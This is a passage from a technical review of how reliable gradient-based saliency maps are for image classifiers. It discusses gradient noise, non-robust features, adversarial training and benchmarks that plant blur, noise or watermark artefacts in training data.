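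A missing feature can have a location. Zhou and colleagues imagine a dataset in which one class has a watermark along the top edge and the other has one along the bottom. A network could recognise the second class by the empty top edge, and a correct map would then highlight a strip of ordinary background. They therefore count importance at either edge as correct. They can do this because the watermark has a fixed position, which missing sharpness does not.

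Hesse and colleagues tested whether ordinary classifiers use the absence of a feature. For each unit near the end of a network, they took the 100 ImageNet pictures that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. The table shows the average response.

| Patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| One that strongly suppresses the unit | 0.94 | 0.03 |

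The team chose the suppressing patches for their low responses, so some drop was likely. But the size of the drop, compared with that for a random patch, shows that unrelated content in a corner can reduce a unit's response to almost nothing. In the team's examples, patterns from a similar breed or species suppress the unit, which would help the classifier tell a Border collie from a Leonberger, for instance. These are semantic features, so the experiment doesn't show how common the effect is for blur or noise.

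A second experiment shows the risk of looking only at features that are present. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch and no malignant one did. To stop the network from using the patch, they penalised any importance that the maps for "benign" gave to it. The network was then 77% accurate on photographs without patches, but when they added patches to malignant lesions, it recognised only 17% of them. It apparently still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy.

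Penalising the patch in the maps for "malignant" as well raised this figure to 43%. Accuracy without patches reached 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data, and the team concludes that the strategy removed the bias. That seems too generous, since the network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% with one. Some of the gap could arise because pasting a bright object onto a photograph might lower any network's accuracy. The comparison doesn't include the unbiased network's accuracy on such pictures.

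### What a smoothness prior removes

Class-score maximisation initially handles the ring well. Within the range from 0 to 1, the alternating pattern has the highest $S$, so the synthesised picture shows the stripes. (Gradient ascent needs a slightly uneven starting image, since the gradient of a uniform ring is zero. It can also stop at a lower peak such as 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, where $S$ is only 4.)

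Now add an image prior that penalises differences between neighbours, with strength $\mu$. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$S - \mu S = (1 - \mu) S.$$

When $\mu$ is below 1, the best image is still the alternating pattern at full contrast. When $\mu$ exceeds 1, the best image is flat, so the picture no longer shows the classifier's only feature, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

Researchers do use this penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, reconstructed photographs from a network's responses to them, and steered the search with

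$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \Big( (x_{i,j+1} - x_{ij})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{ij})^2 \Big)^{\beta/2}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the formula is a version of total variation, and the reconstructions contained isolated spikes. With $\beta = 2$, it is the two-dimensional counterpart of $S$. The spikes disappeared, but the images looked "washed out" because this setting penalises edges more heavily. The penalty for a change from 0 to 1 is 1 if it happens in a single step, but only ¼ if it happens in four equal steps. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is the same in both cases.

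Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, call the smoothness penalty with $\beta = 2$ the most important regulariser in their earlier work. They also use penalties from the same family when maximising a unit's response.

A blank picture at least warns the viewer that something is wrong. A more misleading case arises if the class score depends on both shape and texture. Let $D$ be the total brightness of pixels 1 to 4 minus that of pixels 5 to 8, as a crude stand-in for shape, and let the class score be

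$$C = S + \tfrac{1}{2} D.$$

Without a prior, the best image is still the alternating ring, with a score of 8. Subtract a penalty of $2S$, and the best image has the pixel values

$$0.75,\ 1,\ 1,\ 0.75,\ 0.25,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.25.$$

The picture shows a smooth shape, bright on one side and dark on the other. Its class score is only 2.25, even though it looks like a successful visualisation. Someone who saw only this picture would conclude that the classifier responds to a bright half, and would miss the stripes.

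Comparing the two scores shows that the smooth picture is missing something. The comparison is harder to interpret in a real network, because unrealistic fine patterns also raise the score of images made without a prior. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that fine, structured noise of the kind found in adversarial examples is very unlikely in natural images, which is a good reason to suppress it. But the training images may contain fine patterns that predict the label, as the pictures from different image generators did in the study by Livne and colleagues. The prior then removes these patterns, which the viewer needs to see.

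Penalties on distance from a starting photograph raise a similar problem. When *Feature Accentuation* penalised changes in pixel values, the search produced faint patterns over the whole image. When it instead penalised changes in an early layer of the network, the changes were easier to see and concentrated in the important regions. The paper suggests that edge detectors in the early layers amplify faint differences between pixels. If so, the second penalty gives a clearer picture because it discourages faint, widespread patterns, but the feature may be such a pattern.

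### Where the argument stops

The ring is an extreme case because the texture fills the whole image. If eight alternating pixels sit next to a long stretch of uniform grey, the gradient is large in the striped part and zero in the grey part, except at the border. A map can likewise locate fur on a dog in front of a plain wall.

*From Images to 3D Shape Attributes* (2016) trained a network to judge properties of sculptures and used class activation maps, which are coarse maps similar to Grad-CAM. The maps for "roughness" highlighted rough surfaces, though a map of a set of stools suggested that the network was responding to particular texture frequencies. Maps for properties of the whole object, such as mirror symmetry, were harder to interpret.

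Real networks are also not quadratic. In the ring, every pixel has the same role, and its influence grows steadily with its contrast. In a trained network, some units saturate and others are inactive, so a texture that fills a photograph would rarely produce a perfectly uniform map. A viewer might learn something about the network from the unevenness, or it might only reflect which units are near their thresholds.

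A prior does not always remove texture. The synthesised pictures in *Feature Visualization* showed fur despite the priors, presumably because fur is coarser than one-pixel stripes and the unit responded to it strongly. Whether a pattern survives depends on how much it raises the score relative to its penalty.

Finally, gradients are usually displayed as absolute values, which can hide information. On the alternating ring, the signed gradient is 4, −4, 4, −4 and so on, which is the stripe pattern, but the absolute value is 4 everywhere. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues argue in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2025) that pixels are poorly suited to showing what a model responds to, because moving from one pixel to the next changes only the position. They instead compute the gradient with respect to patterns of different sizes.

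## Is the noise in a gradient map an artefact, or a feature the classifier uses?

The gradient map of an ordinary network looks grainy. If the grain comes from the way the network is built, smoothing it away removes no useful information. But if the classifier relies on fine patterns, the grain may show those patterns. It is also possible that large gradients don't mark the features that decide the class at all.

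The noise reflects a real sensitivity in the classifier, not a computing error. If the gradient alternates between +0.02 and −0.02 from pixel to pixel, adding a very faint pattern with the same alternation raises the class score. Researchers disagree about where this sensitivity comes from and whether it matters for ordinary photographs.

### Grain from pooling and striding

*Saliency strikes back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the noise to the layers that shrink the image. Filters that move two pixels at a time leave a grid in the gradient, as in class-score maximisation, and max-pooling adds to the noise. Max-pooling passes the whole gradient back to the largest response in each block and none to the others. If two blocks have responses (3, 5) and (4, 1), and each pooled value has a gradient of 1, max-pooling passes back (0, 1) and (1, 0), while average-pooling would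 pass back ½ to all four responses.

In a ResNet-50, the share of high-frequency patterns in the gradient jumped at each downsampling step. The share was much lower in a version that downsampled with average pooling instead. An untrained ResNet-50 had nearly the same frequency profile as the trained one, so the architecture alone can produce noise. The trained network's noise may still be meaningful, because two noisy images can have the same mix of frequencies but completely different patterns.

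The team's remedy, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient. To score the resulting map, they insert pixels into a blank image in the map's order of importance, then delete them from the photograph in the same order. A good map should give a high class probability during insertion and a low one during deletion, and the difference is its faithfulness score. They chose the cut-off that maximised this score on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,280 others.

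| Method, on ResNet-50 | Faithfulness before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| VarGrad (variance of the gradient over noisy copies) | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Most methods improved, but the score mainly tests location. Deleting a compact patch of a bird makes it unrecognisable, while deleting the same number of scattered pixels may not. Random smooth blobs scored about zero, so smoothness alone isn't enough for a good score, but it could still help a map that already highlights roughly the right place.

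Muzellec and colleagues also argue that the fine part of the gradient carries no information. They used the gradient to predict how the output changes when the image changes slightly, and the gradient did almost as well with its fine part filtered out. A gradient of zeros or a shuffled gradient did far worse. How much this proves depends on which image changes they tried. Waves of different frequencies are orthogonal, so the fine part of the gradient contributes nothing to the predicted effect of a broad change, and filtering it out can't make that prediction worse. If the change is a one-pixel checkerboard, the filtered gradient predicts no effect, however the network actually responds.

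### Grain from random training

Two networks with the same architecture and training data can also have very different gradient maps. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes. All reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy, so as classifiers they were practically interchangeable. For each photograph, the team computed the mean map $\mu$ over the networks and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel, and compared their sizes:

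$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma \rVert_2}.$$

If three networks have gradients of 5, −3 and 1 on a one-pixel image, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is about 3.3 and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.3.

For the plain gradient, the ratio of the part of the map that networks shared to the part that varied between them was 0.44 to 0.59 across three architectures and two datasets, so the varying part was about twice as large. SmoothGrad, applied on top of Integrated Gradients, reached 0.47 to 0.88, so averaging over noisy copies of the image doesn't remove this variation. Of the methods tested, only Grad-CAM got above 1. Starting every network from the same weights raised the gradient's ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the training images matters too.

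Averaging the maps of $n$ networks multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{n}$, so 30 networks would raise it from 0.59 to about 3.2. The team also used the averaged gradients of 20 networks to maximise class scores. The resulting pictures were often cleaner and seemed to show more complete features of the class.

Whether to average maps across networks depends on the question. Woerl and colleagues have in mind a medical researcher who uses the network only as a tool to find which features of a tissue sample predict the course of a disease. An auditor needs to know which features one particular classifier uses. If one network recognises dogs by their ears and another by their tails, the average map shows both at half strength and describes neither network. The team stresses that the variation between networks doesn't make the individual maps wrong, and an auditor may need the details that averaging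 removes.

### Learning from patterns people can't see

The best evidence that fine patterns can be predictive comes from a 2019 experiment on non-robust features by Ilyas and colleagues. They started with an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used the classifier's gradient to alter each training photograph very slightly until it was classified as a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. For example, a photograph of a dog that was now classified as a cat still looked like a dog to people, but its label was "cat".

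They trained a new network only on these photographs and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the alterations were meaningless, the new network should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class fixed by the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

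The last row reports the harder test. If, for example, every dog is labelled "cat" and every cat "deer", a network that learns from the visible animal will call ordinary dogs cats and be wrong nearly every time. So the 43.7% accuracy must come mostly from the faint alterations. Since these alterations were built from input gradients, the gradients of an ordinary classifier contain patterns that predict the class in new photographs.

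Ilyas and colleagues argue from this that visualisation methods that impose priors on explanations (they cite SmoothGrad and *Feature Visualization*) hide features that are predictive for the model. As long as a model relies on such features, they say, no explanation can be both faithful to it and meaningful to people.

### Replies to the experiment

In August 2019 the journal *Distill* published several replies. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations contained faint traces of ordinary, visible features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Altering a dog image towards "cat" might move the feature from −1 to −0.9. With random labels, that shift creates a correlation that a network can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features that small changes provably can't reverse. After training on the random-label images, it reached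 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the fixed rule it reached 6.8%, which is below chance. Visible features therefore explain some of the 63.3% accuracy with random labels, but apparently none of the 43.7% with the fixed rule.

A sharper challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He looked for alterations that would fool one network while ten others, trained from different starting weights, still gave the right answer. If $f$ is the target network, $f_i$ are the others, $t$ is the wrong class and $y$ the right one, he minimised

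$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big],$$

where $L$ is the training loss, which is low when the network assigns the given class a high probability. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule.

| | Standard alteration | Alteration that spares the other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
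| Accuracy on ordinary photographs after training on the altered ones | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The new alterations worked on the target network almost as well as the standard ones, but another network learned nothing about the classes from them. A network can therefore be highly sensitive to faint patterns that are peculiar to that network.

Nakkiran also showed how such quirks can arise when the data contain no faint clues. He trained a ResNet-18 to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with some pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. A linear classifier for this task withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. By the time the ResNet had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed its answer for almost every test image.

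In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepts these results but says it never meant that all such sensitivity comes from useful features, only that some of it does. The team adds that networks trained under the fixed rule follow the faint patterns more than the visible object. In Nakkiran's replication, this depended on how he limited the alteration. When he limited its overall size, 33.2% of answers matched the faint patterns and 27.3% matched the visible object's training label. When he limited the change at each pixel value, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. The team also welcomes a reply by Hendrycks and Gilmer, who had trained networks to classify images using only their high-frequency part. That result is more relevant to the grain in a gradient map, since a non-robust feature needn't be fine-grained.

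Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether the patterns should be called features. They built CIFAR-10 images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them with three methods that don't use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They then added a linear classifier and divided its accuracy by what the same method achieved with ordinary images. In the worst case, robust features kept 79% of the accuracy and non-robust ones only 31%. Li and colleagues call the non-robust patterns shortcuts that suit one way of training. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to learn what dogs look like, but it matters less for explaining a classifier trained with labels, which may still use a shortcut.

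### Networks with legible gradients

Adversarial training makes a network's gradient maps much easier to read. At each step, it alters the training images, within a small limit, in the way that most increases the network's error, then trains on the altered images. The network can then no longer rely on patterns that a small change reverses. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, describe the effect on class-score maximisation, which changes an image to raise its score for a class. With an ordinary network, this usually just makes a photograph grainy, whereas with an adversarially trained network the result resembles the class. They found the same in classifiers made robust by averaging over noisy copies of the input.

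Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple case, two classes that follow normal distributions with opposite means. If the pixel values vary independently, the best classifier gives pixel value $i$ the weight $\mu_i / \sigma_i^2$, where $\mu_i$ is its mean in one class and $\sigma_i^2$ its variance. If one pixel value averages ±1 with a variance of 1, and another averages ±0.1 with a variance of 0.01, both separate the classes equally well, because each mean lies one standard deviation from zero. But their weights, and so their gradients, are 1 and 10, so the map is brighter at the second pixel, where the class means are closer together.

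Adversarial training replaces the variance in this formula with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma_i^2}{\lambda} + \tfrac{\sigma_i^4}{4}},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the permitted alterations grow. With $\lambda = 10$, the weights become 0.84 and 0.73, so the faint difference no longer dominates.

Changing only the training can remove much of the grain, so pooling is not the whole explanation. But this doesn't show that the lost grain was useful, because a network trained to withstand every small alteration to an image must lose its quirks along with its faint predictive patterns. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that adversarial training gives legible gradients even when the alterations are kept very small, with test accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training. A network can apparently do without much of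 the grain, though an ordinary network may still use it, just as a network can use texture it doesn't need.

Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) found in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that training classifiers directly for legible gradients made them considerably more robust.

### When the gradient highlights an empty block

So far, both sides have assumed that a large gradient marks something relevant to the decision. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested this assumption on images where the location of the relevant feature is known. Each image in the paper's BlockMNIST dataset consists of two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit, which determines the class. The other contains a square with two diagonals, which is the same in every image and so carries no information about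 the class.

The gradient maps of an ordinary ResNet-18 and a simpler network highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained versions highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call it feature leakage when the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. They prove that it occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer, on a simplified version of the data.

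A linear score shows how this can happen. If a network applies the same weights $w$ to both blocks,

$$S = w \cdot x_{\text{top}} + w \cdot x_{\text{bottom}},$$

then its gradient is $w$ in both blocks for every image. As a statement about sensitivity this is correct, since drawing part of a digit over the square would change the score. But the square adds the same amount to the score of every image, so it can't explain why one image got its class rather than another. A classifier that looks for fur anywhere in a photograph could in the same way have large gradients on a bare wall.

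For real photographs, where the true features are unknown, the team trained one new network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest, then compared their accuracy. If large gradients mark the more useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate. This held for gradients from a small network that reads house numbers, but across four datasets the team found that ordinary networks can grossly violate this expectation, while adversarially trained ones met it reasonably well. A new network may use the remaining pixels differently from the original one, so the team built BlockMNIST.

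### Changing the map without changing the predictions

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a mathematical reason to distrust the gradient of a class score. Add the same function $g(x)$ to the scores of all classes. The softmax probabilities stay the same, because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{S_c(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}.$$

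Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes the gradient of each score by $\partial g / \partial x$, which can be anything. For example, if two classes score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73%. If we add 50 times the value of one corner pixel to both scores, the probability stays at 73%, but the corner's entry in each gradient rises by 50 and becomes the brightest point in the map.

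*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) does this with a VGG-19. For a photograph with a football, the altered network's Grad-CAM map for the class score highlighted the upper left corner. The map for the probability did not change.

This example requires someone to tamper with the network. But the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so the training data don't determine what the scores have in common, and some of the grain in an ordinary map could come from such a common term. The gradient of the probability, or of its logarithm, removes this term because it subtracts the average effect on all classes. The training loss is minus the logarithm, and Shah and colleagues report that their results also hold for the gradient of the loss, so feature leakage must have another cause. The alterations in the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues also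 came from a loss, so the patterns the second network learned from can't be a common term either.

Srinivas and Fleuret also suggest that gradients look structured because the class scores can also serve as a model of how likely an image is within each class, in which case the gradient points towards more typical images. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) adds that the gradients of robust classifiers resemble the directions in which a diffusion model moves a noisy image to make it more realistic. On this view, a readable gradient shows what typical members of a class look like, which may not be what separates them from other classes.

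### What smoothing removes

A low-pass filter and SmoothGrad both make maps look cleaner, but they remove different things. The filter discards every fine pattern, including one that the classifier depends on. SmoothGrad's average over the added noise $g$ is the exact gradient of a different classifier:

$$\mathbb{E}_g\left[\frac{\partial S_c(x + g)}{\partial x}\right] = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\, \mathbb{E}_g\big[S_c(x + g)\big].$$

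The right-hand side describes a classifier that averages its score over noisy copies of the image. This averaging does not change a linear classifier, so if the classifier's weights form a one-pixel checkerboard, SmoothGrad preserves the checkerboard, while a low-pass filter removes it. SmoothGrad removes sensitivity that changes from one noisy copy to the next. In a deep network, this may include sensitivity to faint predictive patterns, because the added noise can obscure them.

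If the noise comes from pooling, the filter is the right way to remove it. If it comes from variation between training runs, the right method is to average over networks, and neither form of smoothing can replace that. If there is feature leakage, a smoother map may still highlight the empty block.

To separate the first three sources, an experiment could split the gradient by frequency and by whether independently trained networks share the pattern. Researchers would alter photographs with one piece at a time, relabel them and train a new network on them, as Ilyas and colleagues did. If the new network learned to classify ordinary photographs from the high-frequency, shared piece, a low-pass filter would be discarding predictive features. To test whether the original classifier relies on those features, researchers would also have to remove the same patterns from ordinary photographs and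 measure the drop in its score. Nakkiran's experiment separates shared patterns from those specific to one network, but doesn't split them by frequency. Muzellec and colleagues split by frequency, but didn't test whether another network could learn from the part they removed.

The faithfulness score itself needs testing, and the network that Livne and colleagues trained on unaltered pictures would be a suitable case because it relies on high frequencies to identify image generators. If a low-pass filter also raised the faithfulness of this network's gradient maps, the higher scores for ImageNet classifiers would be weak evidence that the noise in their maps is meaningless.

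## Do saliency maps find blur, hue shifts or noise planted in the training data?

Saliency maps are hard to verify because nobody knows which features most classifiers use. Three research teams therefore planted an artefact in the training images, checked how it affected the network, and tested whether the maps reflected that effect. Each team tried at least one artefact that isn't an object, such as blur, noise or a change in brightness.

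### Random labels for bird photographs

A network may not use a planted artefact if the rest of the image also predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier benchmark, which gave dogs and birds different backgrounds and counted only the background as correct to highlight. A network trained on those images could also do well using the animals alone.

Their own design makes the birds useless as a clue. They collected 1,200 Flickr photographs of each species and paired species that are easy to confuse, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. Each photograph kept its label with probability $r$ and otherwise got the label of the other species. A network that ignores the artefact then has an expected accuracy of at most

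$$p^* = \max(r, 1 - r).$$

In the main experiment $r$ was 0.5, so every label was a coin toss and the limit was 50%. The team then added the artefact to all photographs with one of the two new labels. Each pair of species had 200 test photographs, and the chance of guessing 95% of them correctly is less than 1 in $10^{43}$, so a network that reaches 95% must be using the artefact.

There were five artefacts. The first blurred everything outside a circle, and the second darkened the centre of the picture. The third shifted the hue of a vertical stripe, and the fourth replaced some of the pixels in a vertical stripe with random colours. The fifth was a watermark consisting of the letters "IMG" and four random digits, placed at random inside a fixed rectangle.

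Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with one artefact, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For those networks, they computed the attribution share, which is the fraction of a map's total importance that falls inside the region where the artefact can appear. This share should be close to 1.

The five methods tested were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. Earlier sections cover the first three. LIME is the only one of the five that doesn't use gradients. It hides segments of the image and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the output. SHAP is a family of methods that approximate Shapley values, which divide a total fairly among its contributors. Researchers often contrast SHAP with gradient methods, but the version tested here was GradientSHAP, which is closely related to Integrated Gradients and averages over many reference images.

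No method consistently placed close to 100% of the importance inside the region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% inside regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A pixel inside the region therefore received about 3.3 times as much importance as one outside it. But SHAP's success depended strongly on the artefact, and the watermark gave the best results in each of three further tests.

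The first followed the networks during training. As accuracy rises, the network must rely more on the artefact, so the share should rise too. The share rose most consistently for SHAP on watermarks, and the trend was weak or noisy for the other methods and artefacts.

The second varied how visible the artefact was but not its region. For example, the watermark's font size ranged from 7 to 15 pixels, and the noise replaced between 2% and 10% of the pixels in the stripe. The share should have stayed high because the network used the artefact at every strength. Instead, SHAP highlighted large watermarks better than small ones, and no method reliably found the faint artefacts, which people most need help noticing.

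In the third test, the team raised $r$ so that the birds became informative again. If the network is nearly perfect with the artefact and has an accuracy of at most $r$ without it, the Shapley value of the artefact region is at least $1.5 - r$ of the total. With $r = 0.8$, the region should get at least 70%. The share SHAP gave to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as predicted. The plain gradient also followed the predicted range, but only for photographs with the watermark. For the other artefacts, even SHAP, which is meant to approximate Shapley values, showed no such trend.

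Zhou and colleagues also found that maps often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence determined the answer. They suspect that the network responds to the watermark and defaults to the other class without it. On their project page, they write that the methods "mostly can't" identify features known to be important.

### Is a share of 69% a failure?

The attribution share is a strict measure. It can be low even when a person looking at the map would spot the artefact at once. If an artefact covers 5% of the image and its pixels are ten times as bright in the map as the rest, its share is only 34%, because the faint values elsewhere add up.

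High accuracy shows that the correct answers come from the artefact, but the class score may still respond to the bird. If changing the bird's feathers moves the score slightly without changing the answer, a gradient map that highlights the feathers correctly shows what the score is sensitive to. Nakkiran's network for black and white images was extremely sensitive to patterns that had nothing to do with its task.

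This is a reason to trust the gradient as a derivative, but not as an explanation of why the classifier works. In response to a similar objection, Zhou and colleagues argue that errors from other features affect at most 5% of the answers, and that users most need to know where the other 95% come from.

### Tags, stripes and a blurred background

Users inspecting a saliency map rarely know which artefact to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore tested known and unknown artefacts separately. They used hand X-rays (which the network sorts by bone age), X-rays of arthritic knees, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

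To confirm that a network relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. The network counted as relying on the artefact if more than 85% of these images switched to the artefact's class. A "normal" network had a rate below 10% for all the artefacts. The switching shows that the artefact can override the rest of the image, but it is weaker evidence than Zhou and colleagues have, because the labels were intact and the network could also learn from the bones.

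The team compared maps by structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Three scores follow from it:

- The known-artefact score compares the map of a network that relies on the artefact with an ideal map that marks only the artefact. The image contains the artefact, and a high score is good.
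- The unknown-artefact score uses images without the artefact. It compares the maps of a network that relies on it and a normal network. A high score is bad, because nothing in the map would alert the user.
- The false-alarm score compares the same two kinds of network on images with the artefact. A high score is bad here too, because the map would cast suspicion on a normal network. In a variant, the team compares the normal network's map with the ideal map.

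In the table, the first three columns of numbers give the similarity to the ideal map, and the last two give the unknown-artefact score.

| Images | Method | Tag, network relies on it | Tag, normal network | Blur, network relies on it | Unknown tag | Unknown blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
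| | Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
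| | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

For tags, the known-artefact scores are moderate to high, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps can confirm a visible artefact that the user already suspects. But normal networks score nearly as high. For dogs, the gradient maps of normal networks scored 0.76 for similarity to the ideal "tag only" map, against 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag. The gap in the expected direction is largest, at 0.21, for Integrated Gradients on hands. A map that highlights the tag is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it, unless the user also knows what a normal network's map looks like.

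The blur scores are much lower, between 0.13 and 0.35. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues, but there are two reasons to doubt the size of the drop. The first is the similarity measure, which contains the factor that Binder and colleagues criticised in the 2018 randomisation tests. The ideal map for blur presumably marks the whole background evenly. A grainy map has a covariance of about zero with an evenly bright area, so its similarity would be close to zero even if all its importance fell on the background, which would give it a perfect attribution share of 1.

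The second is a conflict within the paper's appendix. Another table gives blur scores for hands of 0.70 for the gradient, 0.84 for SmoothGrad, 0.49 for Integrated Gradients and 0.92 for guided backpropagation. The paper doesn't define the label on these scores, but the matching table for tags has 0.68, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.92, fairly close to the known-artefact scores above, so the label may well refer to the same comparison. The paper's conclusions match the low blur scores. If the high ones were right, the maps would detect blur about as well as tags.

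### Would the maps raise an alarm?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-artefact scores that the maps don't reveal an artefact the user doesn't suspect. The guided backpropagation scores, which range from 0.64 to 0.75, fit this conclusion. But the tag scores for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients lie between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity or just above it on the team's own scale. With these methods, the maps of the two kinds of network look quite different, so the scores are poor evidence that a user would notice nothing wrong.

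Adebayo and colleagues don't report how similar the maps of two normal networks are, though they could have measured this because they trained five networks with different random seeds for each condition. The comparison matters because Woerl and colleagues found that gradient maps differ greatly between networks that differ only in the randomness of their training. If two normal networks also score about 0.37, the artefact has no detectable effect on these maps, whereas a score of 0.8 would mean that it has a clear effect.

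Their conclusion could still be right for a simpler reason. A user usually has no normal network to compare theirs with, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes such a case. Its network learned to recognise sheep by a red patch that the researchers had added to the training images, and then classified a sheep without a patch as a cow. The Grad-CAM map of that picture couldn't show the patch. The researchers instead looked for the training image that most influenced the prediction and marked the pixels responsible, which revealed the patch.

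Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team warned one group that the classifier might rely on an artefact. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw TCAV scores, and others saw the most influential training images. TCAV measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects a class. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

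| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Relies on artefact, no warning | Relies on artefact, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV requires someone to supply the suspected concept, so they did not discover an unknown artefact.

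The SmoothGrad maps did have some effect, however. In both groups, people who saw them gave the faulty classifier a median rating one point lower than the normal one, whereas people without an explanation never rated it lower. Adebayo and colleagues mark the rating of 3 from the unwarned group as statistically significant, but not the same rating from the warned group. Since 3 is the midpoint of the scale, the maps may have made people hesitate without showing them what was wrong. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether anyone identified the artefact.

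### Watermarks that carry no information

The high scores of normal networks could mean that maps highlight a visible artefact just because it stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Feature salience*, a preprint from February, by varying whether the artefact helped predict the class. They trained small CNNs on three versions of a set of 9,600 cat and dog pictures. The first version had no watermarks. In the second, a translucent logo appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was informative. In the third, it appeared on half of each and was uninformative.

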